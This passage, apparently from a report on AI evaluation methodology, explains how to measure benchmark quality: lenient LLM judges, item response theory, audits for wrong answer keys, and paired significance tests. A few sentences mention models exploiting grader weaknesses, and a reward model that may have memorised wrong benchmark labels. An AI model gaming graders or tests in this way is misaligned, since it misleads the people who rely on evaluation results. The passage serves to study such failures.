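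OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests, and others have tests that accept incomplete fixes. Engineers judged accepting incomplete fixes to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while an automated review put the figure at 4.1%. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the 30% estimate is roughly right, a model that passes 80.3% of tasks must have passed some of the broken ones.

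### Judge models and the tendency to accept

Language models acting as graders tend to accept bad work, which is the opposite of the error answer checkers tend to make. Jain and colleagues asked 14 models to judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and compared the verdicts with human labels for the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would have J = 0.21.

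Human labelers judged 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback valid, against 95.4% for Claude Opus 3. A judge that accepted 96% of valid and 75% of invalid feedback from both models would score them at 93.2% and 95.0%, shrinking a gap of nearly nine points to less than two. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the least valid feedback (83.8%), so its Youden's J was only 0.37. Majority voting among the 14 judges helped little, catching only 19.2% of invalid feedback.

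The very lenient grader in the table of worked examples is close to a real one. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, a language model checking its own answers to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, caught only 9–13% of the wrong answers and rejected few correct ones.

Some models make the opposite mistake and reject correct responses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, although the wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. People and models can also deliberately exploit a grader's weaknesses, which raises its false-positive rate.

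One cause of leniency is that a judge may be unable to answer the question itself. Krumdick and colleagues gave judges one correct and one incorrect response to the same question and used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the judges' choices agreed with the experts'. Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer itself and 0.30 on questions it could not. With an expert-written reference answer, the figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

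A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers for mathematics and reasoning in MT-Bench were incorrect or had invalid reasoning. When they gave judges deliberately wrong references, the judges rejected many correct responses and agreed with experts less than they did with no reference.

### Mistakes by stronger models are harder to catch

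A grader's error rates can also change when the models it grades improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without reference answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the graders showed the same pattern.

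The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the fall is not simply due to strong models failing on different problems. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution looks sound. When they used another model to look for obvious errors, it found fewer in the solutions written by stronger models.

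Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of correct solutions from either model. Its J is then 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.12 for Qwen3-32B. If it graded two models as strong as Qwen3-32B with true pass rates of 80% and 70%, their scores would differ by only 1.2 points. Between a weak and a strong model, the grader can instead widen the gap. If Llama-3.1-8B had a true pass rate of 70% and Qwen3-32B one of 80%, their scores would be 76.1% and 92.6%, because the grader accepts a much larger share of the stronger model's wrong solutions. A single grader can therefore exaggerate progress from one generation of models to the next and hide differences among the newest.

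Hard problems also cause graders to reject more correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a judge that gets the problem wrong may reject a correct solution. In their set of hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. Gupta and Joshi report that, across the study, judges rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter.

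The models in this study are well behind those of late 2026, but the decline in error detection also appeared when Zhou and colleagues tested reasoning models and the larger Qwen3-235B. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o, a much larger and stronger grader, made little difference to how well grading filtered out mistakes in strong models' answers.

### Grading without a rubric

On a longer scale, a weak grader can squeeze the scores of good and bad answers into a narrow range. Lin (2026) studied this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Lin added a sheet of official answers and an empty sheet to mark the ends of the scale.

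The same six configurations then graded every sheet three times. Six other, more expensive configurations, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, graded every sheet once. Their scores were nearly the same as those from the cheaper configurations.

Lin measured agreement among the six cheaper judges with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. The questions fell into four groups by how much guidance the examiners had published. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

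| Published guidance | Agreement | Average range of judges' scores for one answer | Spread between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a reference answer only | 0.466 | 0.080 | 0.043 |
| One criterion with two levels | 0.983 | 0.019 | 0.276 |
| One criterion with three or more levels | 0.953 | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| Two or more criteria | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.233 |

Judges without a rubric had an agreement of only 0.466. Lin shows that this was because they gave different answers similar scores. The spread between answers was about a fifth of its usual size, while the judges' scores for any one answer differed by about as much as they did on questions with detailed rubrics.

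The intraclass correlation is roughly the variance between answers divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases, a spread of 0.221 between answers gives an agreement of 0.95, and a spread of 0.043 gives 0.43. Both figures are close to the measured values. Individual judges' marks were also most repeatable on the questions without rubrics, because they gave every answer about the same mark.

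Most questions in the group without rubrics were essays, so the answers themselves may have been more alike. Lin therefore had the six judges regrade the same answers to twelve questions that did have rubrics, this time with less guidance. Removing the criteria but keeping any official answer had no measurable effect, with agreement at 0.880 before and 0.888 after.

When Lin removed the official answer as well, agreement fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074 on average. On the five questions where the full rubric had clearly separated the answers, the median spread fell to 68% of its original size. A mathematics question and a civics question kept their full spread, apparently because the judges could work out the answers themselves. On questions that needed the official answer, the spread shrank to 30–36%. The answers being graded had not changed, so the judges missed differences they had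 detected when they had the official answer. This evidence comes from few questions, and each judge graded each answer only once per condition.

The six models' essays, by contrast, scored within 0.04 of one another whether the judges had a 26-level rubric or no guidance. Without human markers, Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges were unable to see which were better.

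## Which test items separate models and which do not?

Some items cannot separate a given group of models even with a perfect grader, and others rank weaker models above stronger ones. A tester can find both kinds in a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each item. Benchmark reports usually give only the average of each row. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the full table, because the columns show how hard each item is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones.

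### A worked example

Suppose six models take a test of 45 items. The table shows their results on five of the items (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and their scores on the other 40.

| Model | Score on the other 40 items | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 32 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 28 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
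| E | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of models that pass | | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Correlation with the other 40 items | | none | none | 0.93 | 0.00 | −0.82 |

Classical test theory, the older branch of test statistics, uses the share of models that pass as the measure of an item's difficulty, so a higher value means an easier item. Its measure of discrimination is the correlation between the item and the rest of the test:

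r = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here m₁ is the mean score on the other items among models that pass this one, m₀ is the mean among models that fail it, s is the standard deviation of those scores (8.64 in the example), and p is the share of models that pass. For item 3, m₁ is 32 and m₀ is 16, so r = 16 / 8.64 × 0.5 = 0.93.

Items 1 and 2 have no correlation because their columns do not vary. Item 1 is probably too easy for these models, though a grader that accepts everything would produce the same column. Item 2 may be too hard, or its answer key may be wrong. Item 3 separates the three stronger models from the three weaker ones.

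Scores on item 4 vary, but they are unrelated to scores on the rest of the test. The wording may be ambiguous, the models may be guessing, or the item may test a skill that the others don't. Item 5 has the typical pattern of a wrong answer key. If the key lists B but the right answer is C, strong models lose the mark for answering C, while weak models that choose B get it.

This diagnosis works only if most of the other items are sound. If the test had only these five items, the best one (item 3) would have a correlation of −0.73 with the other four and would look worse than the one with the wrong key (item 5), which would have −0.61.

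### Counting separated pairs

Another way to measure an item's contribution is to count the pairs of models it separates. If k of M models pass an item, each of those k models differs from each of the M − k that fail, so the item separates k(M − k) pairs. In the example, items 3 and 4 each separate 9 of the 15 possible pairs and item 5 separates 8.

The count ignores the direction of the difference. Item 3 puts all nine of its pairs in the same order as the rest of the test. Item 4 puts five pairs in that order and four in the opposite order, and item 5 puts all eight in the opposite order.

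Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, counted the pairs of models that items separated in IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and an item separates at most 36 of them, when six models pass and six fail.

| Models that pass | Items | Share of items | Pairs separated by each item | Share of all separations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
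| All 12 or none | 148 | 36.5% | 0 | 0% |
| 11 or 1 | 72 | 17.7% | 11 | about 13% |
| 10, 3 or 2 | 52 | 12.8% | 20–27 | about 18% |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 33.0% | 27–36 | 68.9% |

All twelve models passed 143 items and all failed another 5, so more than a third of the benchmark had no effect on the ranking. One third of the items accounted for over two thirds of the separations between models. An item that only one model fails still separates that model from the other eleven.

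Benchmark builders cannot reliably predict which items will be hard. The IndiaFinBench annotator labelled each question easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models.

These counts come from strict matching of each answer against a reference text, so some of the separation reflects the form of the answers. Numerical questions had the widest range of scores, from 48.9% to 84.8%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the bottom. Over the whole benchmark, that model ranked tenth under strict matching and first when another model judged the answers. The correlation between the two methods' rankings was −0.27, which is not distinguishable from zero with only twelve models. The judge was a small model that also made mistakes, so its ranking is not accurate either.

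### The two-parameter curve

An item's pass rate and correlation depend on which models took the test. Adding six stronger models to the worked example might make item 2 the best at separating models. Item response theory (IRT) is designed to describe items in terms that stay the same when the group of models changes.

IRT gives each model an ability, θ, and each item a curve that shows the chance that a model with a given ability will pass. In the two-parameter version, the curve is:

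P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. A higher b means a harder item, the reverse of the classical measure. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the curve rises around that point. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e^a, which is about 7.4 when a = 2 and 2.7 when a = 1. If a is 0, the curve is flat and ability makes no difference. If a is negative, stronger models are less likely to pass, as with item 5.

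The analyst sees only which items each model passed or failed. Software then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make these results most probable. Ability has no natural unit, so analysts usually set the tested models' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

In this model, passing an item with a = 2 counts as much towards the ability estimate as passing two items with a = 1. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates. IRT can rank models with identical total scores, but the ranking is only as reliable as the estimates of a.

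### Why difficulty has to match ability

Fisher information measures how much one response to an item narrows down a model's ability. For the two-parameter curve it is:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so an item is most informative about models whose ability equals its difficulty. If a model is almost certain to pass or fail, the result reveals little about its ability. The table compares an easy item with high discrimination (a = 2, b = 0) and a hard item with lower discrimination (a = 1, b = 3).

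| Model's ability | Chance of passing the easy item | Information | Chance of passing the hard item | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 4.7% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.42 | 11.9% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.07 | 26.9% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |

For a model with ability 3, one response to the hard item gives as much information as about 25 responses to the easy item, even though the easy item has twice the discrimination. Models with abilities 2 and 3 would differ by less than two percentage points on a test of items like the easy one, and by 23 points on a test of items like the hard one.

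Information adds up across items if a model's answers are independent once its ability is fixed. The standard error of the ability estimate is then roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With a hundred of the easy items, the standard error would be about 0.1 for a model of ability 0 and about 1 for a model of ability 3. *Fluid language model benchmarking* (Hofmann, 2025) proposes choosing different items for different models for this reason, and compares giving every model the same items to giving schoolchildren and college students the same exam.

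### Sharp items that cannot rank the best models

Real benchmarks show the same difference between high discrimination and high information. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed the results of twelve models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They used a curve with two more parameters:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The floor, c, is the pass rate of very weak models, which can be well above zero on multiple-choice questions. The ceiling, d, is the pass rate of very strong models. The PSN-IRT method uses one neural network to estimate each model's ability and another to estimate each item's four parameters. On held-out results, it predicted passes and fails with 80% accuracy, compared with 71–72% for conventional methods of fitting the same curve.

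The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1, while leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 had estimated abilities above 3. MATH, a set of competition math problems, had the highest average discrimination of the 11 benchmarks but ranked tenth in Fisher information. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranked last in discrimination but first in Fisher information.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues then used each measure to select 1,000 items and ranked the models on those items. They used Kendall's tau to compare these rankings with one based on people's votes between chatbot answers. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for only the stronger models.

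| Items used | Agreement with human preference | Variance of the models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.24 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.24 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 with the highest discrimination | 0.38 | 0.0000 |
| 1,000 with the highest Fisher information | 0.90 | 0.0030 |

The items with the highest discrimination only separated strong models from weak ones, and gave the strong models practically identical scores. With the weak models included, these items produced by far the largest variance of any selection, so a benchmark builder who tested them on a mixed group would have thought them excellent.

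The agreement of 0.90 is impressive, but it comes from only the eight stronger models. These form at most 28 pairs, so moving one model in the ranking can change the figure considerably. Human preference is also an imperfect standard for a set of items that includes mathematics and code.

### Finding wrong keys and faulty graders

In a benchmark with thousands of items, a negative correlation between two items is a useful warning sign. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model's average score, the usual summary, captures everything the test reveals about its ability, then no two items should be negatively correlated across models. Items whose correlations with the others are low or negative therefore go to the top of the list for human review.

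They applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each, and gave experts the 50 most suspicious items from each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had real flaws. The experts found ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults.

One GSM8K question asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gives prices to two decimal places. A human check of the first 100 GSM8K questions found about 30 invalid ones, and faulty grading was the cause in 93% of those. Such flaws can greatly affect a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 went from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after a revision of GSM8K.

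An item can also reward a misunderstanding. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, includes a prompt in Australian slang that asks for a scheming character who is a "bird", meaning a woman. The item is meant to test whether a model will write a harmful stereotype, but models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird scored better.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the four-parameter curve to look for wrong labels. They first estimate the models' abilities, then fit each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling at 1, so that very strong models always agree with the label, and once with it at 0, so that they never do. If the second curve fits the results better, the label is probably wrong.

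Land and Bikel ran this test with 114 models on seven benchmarks containing 20,986 items, and it flagged 874. Among the 200 with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong labels, leaving aside items where either answer was defensible. Among all 874, 81% had wrong or debatable labels, compared with 3% of the items the test did not flag. GPT-5.4 reviewed the items for this comparison because people could not review 20,000, but Land and Bikel checked the strongest flags by hand.

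In one flagged item, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The answer key gives their total as 150, but the correct total is 240, which is not among the options. Another item asks about the path of falling prey. Its original source had the correct answer, 209.1 metres, but the key changed to 198.7 when the question entered MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and the error later carried over to JudgeBench.

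A simpler method provides much of this benefit without IRT. Land and Bikel also ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, and 91.5% of the top 200 had wrong labels. This method requires knowing which models are strongest.

Items that every model fails need separate treatment because no curve can be fitted to them. Land and Bikel found 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the answer key. They inspected all 27 and judged 22 to have wrong labels and 5 to be matters of taste. Most came from benchmarks that offer only two answers. A model that guesses should pass such an item half the time, so unanimous failure suggests that the key is wrong. On open-ended problems, unanimous failure is weaker evidence of a wrong key, since the problem may just be hard.

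### When a negative correlation is a false alarm

A correct answer key, like a wrong one, can produce a pass rate that falls as model ability rises. Land and Bikel's method flagged six items from GPQA Diamond, where other experts had checked every answer. Weaker models seem to guess at random on these items, while stronger ones seem to know enough to choose a tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel lacked the expertise to settle these cases and assumed that the keys were right, so some of the six keys may still be wrong.

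Zhou, Huang and colleagues are less cautious about the same benchmark, GPQA Diamond. They found low ceilings for many of its items and attribute them mainly to vague or badly designed questions. But they used twelve models, none of them recent, so the low ceilings could equally mean that the items were too hard for those models. Someone who can answer the questions would have to check whether they are flawed or just hard.

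Negative correlations also arise when items need different skills, and Truong and colleagues show that their rule can fail when a benchmark's items draw on very different mixtures of abilities. A flag is a reason to review an item rather than delete it automatically, because deletion could remove the only items that test an unusual skill.

### How few items can reproduce a ranking

If a third of the items account for most of the separation between models, a much smaller test may be enough. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) examined this with 213 models and five benchmarks. It defines an item's discrimination as the difference between how plausible the correct answer appears when a model knows the material and when it does not.

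One study divided each benchmark's items into five groups by discrimination, or how well an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The most discriminating group ranked the models much as the full benchmark did, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. On some benchmarks, the least discriminating group's ranking was negatively correlated with the full benchmark's.

Wang and colleagues built a small test by grouping items with similar parameters and keeping one from each group. They then used a model's answers on this test to predict its results on the remaining items. With 300 items, or 2.5% of MMLU-Pro, they estimated the full scores of models not used in the fitting with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. Across the five benchmarks, the average error was 2.3 points at the largest subset sizes.

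Errors of one or two points are small compared with the differences among 213 varied models, but they can exceed the gap between two leading models. The method also depends on good estimates of discrimination. On GPQA, the first, more basic version of Wang and colleagues' method had an error of 2.7 points, compared with 2.1 for a simpler method that grouped items by which models passed them.

A short test that reproduces the full test's ranking also reproduces the faults in that ranking. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to items with higher discrimination, two of the ten leading models on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, moved five places. The full ranking had depended partly on items that separate models poorly.

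### Estimates from too few models

With a small group of models, an item can look excellent by luck. Suppose three of six models pass an item for reasons unrelated to ability. There are 20 ways to choose three models from six, so on average one such item in 20 will be passed by exactly the three strongest models, like item 3 in the worked example. With twelve models and six random passes, the chance that the six strongest models are the ones that pass is one in 924.

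Land and Bikel measured the effect by repeating their audit with fewer models. They kept the range of abilities similar and checked the 100 items with the strongest signal.

| Number of models | Wrong labels among the top 100 flags |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

Similar models add less information than varied ones, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Land and Bikel left out models whose results nearly duplicated another model's. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

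In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four methods for fitting item response theory models over 18,000 simulated conditions, where they knew the true abilities and item parameters. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The more scalable methods could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

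This is a serious concern for PSN-IRT, which belongs to one of the four types Jiang and colleagues tested. Its twelve models form a small, clustered group of eight strong ones and four much weaker ones. Zhou, Huang and colleagues checked that their estimates were stable by refitting on random subsets of the items, but that does not show whether the estimates would hold with twelve different models.

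### Items that will separate future models

An item that separates no models today may separate the next generation. Take an item with discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 3. A model with ability 1 passes it 1.8% of the time, so twelve such models would all fail it in about 80% of cases. For a model with ability 3, the same item has a Fisher information of 1, the most it can provide. A builder who keeps only items that separate current models will discard it, and the benchmark will stop separating models sooner.

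Zhou, Huang and colleagues measure an item's remaining potential to separate models by the slope of its curve at the ability of the best current model. A steep slope means a slightly better model would be noticeably more likely to pass. By this measure, GPQA Diamond had the most remaining potential of the 11 benchmarks and GSM8K had the least. The slope is only as reliable as the fitted curve, and an item that no model has passed provides little data for fitting one. A builder keeping such items for future use should first have an expert confirm their answers.

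### Separating models on the wrong trait

An item can have high discrimination, a correct answer key and suitable difficulty, yet still separate models on something other than what the benchmark is meant to measure. A two-parameter curve cannot reveal this, because it is fitted on the assumption that a single ability explains all the results.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, allows for several abilities at once. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten belong to a safety suite. Ai2 did not give the method these categories, but the two main abilities it found matched them.

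Most benchmarks correlated with the ability they were meant to measure, but two from the safety suite did not. BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also linked BBQ to reasoning. One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi through an app, tests for age bias but also requires a model to keep track of who did what.

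WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, and it counts a lack of that knowledge as the desired result. Its scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning, so the models that looked safest by this measure were mostly the weakest. Ai2 notes that this does not make the benchmark faulty, since a tester may want to measure ignorance of dangerous material. But a difference in WMDP scores is poor evidence of a difference in willingness to refuse harmful requests.

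A single benchmark can also measure both safety and reasoning. In WildJailbreak, harmful prompts mainly measured safety, while harmless prompts, which test for unnecessary refusals, were more closely related to reasoning. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 5,255 safety items and 192 models, and likewise found that no single safety ability could summarise its benchmarks.

Items can also measure memorisation by accident, because a model that has memorised a wrong label gains marks for agreeing with it. Land and Bikel checked which models agreed with the labels that their audit had flagged as wrong. On preference benchmarks, one reward model, which scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of these labels, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks.

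BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would pass a question 79% of the time without using that model's answer to it, compared with 70% when using the model's average score on the benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on held-out questions. The abilities BenchMIRT identifies also depend on which benchmarks an analyst includes, and all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier.

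Ai2 could keep only 10% of the questions and get nearly the same assessment of the models' safety and reasoning. It warns that someone could misuse the information needed to choose those questions by removing the most informative safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model would pass.

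## When are two benchmark scores too close to call?

A benchmark's items are a sample of the questions its builders could have asked, and a different sample would have given each model a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample to the next. If a model passes a share p of n items, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 90% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 88.1% to 91.9%. A tester needs four times as many items to halve the interval's width.

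### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose model A passes 90% of the 1,000 items and model B passes 88%. B's standard error is 1.03 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.95² + 1.03²) = 1.40 points

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 2 / 1.40, or about 1.4. The conventional threshold for a significant difference is 1.96, so by this calculation the models are too close to call.

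But the two models answered the same items, and their results on each one contain information that the averages leave out:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| A fails | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The models agree on 900 items, which add nothing to the gap. The whole difference comes from the other 100, of which A wins 60 and B wins 40. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to favour A as B. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for pass/fail results, compares the split with that expectation:

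z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0

The unpaired calculation gives a lower z because it counts the variation between easy and hard items as noise, although that variation affects both models alike. If the models' successes were unrelated, the two models would differ on about 196 items, and the paired test would also give a z of 1.4. If A passed everything that B passed and 20 more items, z would be 4.5. The two averages are the same in all these cases, so readers can't run the paired test if a leaderboard publishes only averages.

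A z of 2.0 is still borderline at the usual 5% limit. McNemar's approximation gives a p-value of 0.046, while an exact binomial test gives 0.057.

### How many comparisons lack enough data?

A benchmark can produce a significant gap and still be too small to detect a gap of that size dependably. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates how many shared items a paired test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a given gap at the 5% level:

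N* = 7.85 × σ² / gap²

Here σ² is the variance of the item-by-item differences, each of which is 1, 0 or −1. The resolution ratio, q, is the actual number of items divided by N*, and Kotawala calls a comparison resolved if q is at least 1. In the example, σ² is 0.0996 and the gap is 0.02, so N* is about 1,950 and q is 0.51. An unpaired test would need about 3,840 items per model.

For a single pair, q is just z in another form, and it reaches 1 when z is about 2.8. A q below 1 does not show that the models are equal, and the difference between their scores can still be statistically significant.

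Kotawala applied the formula to five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of the 40 resulting comparisons, 11 were unresolved.

| Gap between the two scores | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 |

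A large number of items was not enough to settle the closest comparisons. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion with 10,042 items, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points. As in the worked example, the gap was significant under McNemar's approximation but not under the exact test, and its q was about one half.

On the leaderboard's second version, Kotawala compared neighbours among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items. Four of the nine comparisons were unresolved. The models ranked second and third differed by 1.73 points, and 778 items would have been enough to resolve that gap. Resolving the slightly larger gap of 1.88 points between the models ranked fifth and sixth would have taken 5,786 items. The second and third models passed and failed nearly the same items (a correlation of 0.93), while the fifth and sixth overlapped much less (0.45).

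These calculations treat the items as independent, but items on one subject may favour the same model, and then they carry less information than an equal number of unrelated items. Kotawala adjusted for this by grouping the items into MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, which raised the number of unresolved comparisons from four to six. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent items would have been enough to separate them. But the gap came mostly from a few subjects, so the adjustment raised the number of items needed to 13,621, more than the benchmark has. A benchmark with a different mix of subjects might have put those two models closer together or in the opposite order.

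The adjustment depends on how the analyst groups the items. The number of unresolved comparisons, out of nine, stayed at four with random groups, rose to five with halves of subjects, and rose to nine with groups based on difficulty.

Each pair also needs stronger evidence when many pairs are tested. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly by chance at the 5% level. When Kotawala applied a common correction for this to the 40 comparisons on the first leaderboard, the number left unresolved rose from 11 to 14.

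Testers can underestimate how many items they need to compare two models. If the models score 65% and 60% and their results have a correlation of 0.3, the comparison needs 1,028 shared items. Several standard calculators return 736 items per model for an unpaired comparison, and a tester who multiplies that by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing gets 515. This is about half the number needed because the calculation adjusts the variance of one model's score, while the variance of the difference includes both models' scores. Kotawala does not claim that published evaluations have made this mistake.

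The discriminability score in *Benchmark²* counts any gap above two percentage points as meaningful, whatever the size of the test. Two points is less than one unpaired standard error for two models near 85% on MATH-500, but more than three standard errors for two models near 70% on MMLU-Pro. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer is worth 3.3 points and any difference counts as meaningful. Two models near 50% on AIME would need to differ by about 25 points for an unpaired test to find the difference significant.

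*Benchmark²* therefore gives no count of comparisons that lack enough data, but Qian and colleagues did repeatedly redraw the items at random and rank the models again each time. On the full benchmarks, the average Kendall's tau between two such rankings was 0.59. Without ties, that would mean about one pair of models in five changed order between redraws.

### Two older measures of a whole test

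Counting the pairs of models that a single item separates, as in the previous section, has a counterpart for whole tests. The psychologist George Ferguson proposed it in 1949. Hankins (2007), in *Questionnaire discrimination*, gives the formula for a test of k pass/fail items:

δ = ((k + 1) / k) × (1 − Σfᵢ² / n²)

Here n is the number of test takers and fᵢ is the number whose total is i. The second bracket is the share of pairs with different totals, and the first factor scales it so that the maximum is 1. Suppose ten models take a test of four items. If two models get each possible total from 0 to 4, δ is 1. If eight models get 4 and two get 3, δ is 0.40. If all ten get the same total, δ is 0.

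Hankins used δ to show that a test can lose discrimination while its reliability barely changes. In a survey of 14,761 people, a 12-question health questionnaire had almost the same reliability whether its four answer options were scored as four levels (0.88) or as two (0.89). But with two levels, 54.2% of people had a total score of zero, and δ fell from 0.96 to 0.73.

*Understanding Ferguson's δ* (Terluin, Knol and colleagues, 2009), a reply to Hankins, describes two serious weaknesses in Ferguson's measure. First, δ counts differences caused by measurement error as discrimination. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, a grader that tossed a coin for each response would give different totals to about 98% of model pairs, so δ would be about 0.98 over many models. Second, δ depends heavily on who takes the test. The same depression questionnaire had a δ of 0.295 among 3,852 employees, most of whom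 had no symptoms, and 0.977 among 177 patients with depressive symptoms. Terluin and colleagues conclude that δ describes a population and should be abandoned as a measure of a test. The same objection applies to a benchmark whose δ comes from a mixture of weak and strong models.

Tetsuya Sakai's measure for search engines deals with the first weakness by requiring each difference to be statistically significant. Sakai (2006), in *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap*, proposed it to compare the formulas that researchers use to score lists of search results:

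discriminative power = pairs of systems that differ significantly / all pairs of systems

Sakai tests each pair of systems with the bootstrap, which redraws the search topics at random many times to estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce. *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Sakai, 2007) applied this test, with 1,000 redraws, to the 105 pairs formed by 15 systems from different teams, using one set of 50 topics in Chinese and one of 47 in Japanese. The systems, topics and relevance judgements stayed the same, so any change in discriminative power came from the scoring formula. The popular formula nDCG became insensitive when its setting for the searcher's patience was high, while Sakai's own Q-measure remained stable.

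A grader that tossed coins would separate only about 5% of pairs at the 5% significance level, compared with 98% under Ferguson's approach. With 105 pairs, 5% is still about five false differences. A later note on the software from NTCIR, the project behind these search tests, recommends testing all pairs together. Sakai's measure still depends on which systems take part, and a consistent bias in the scores can raise it.

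### Saturation and stagnation

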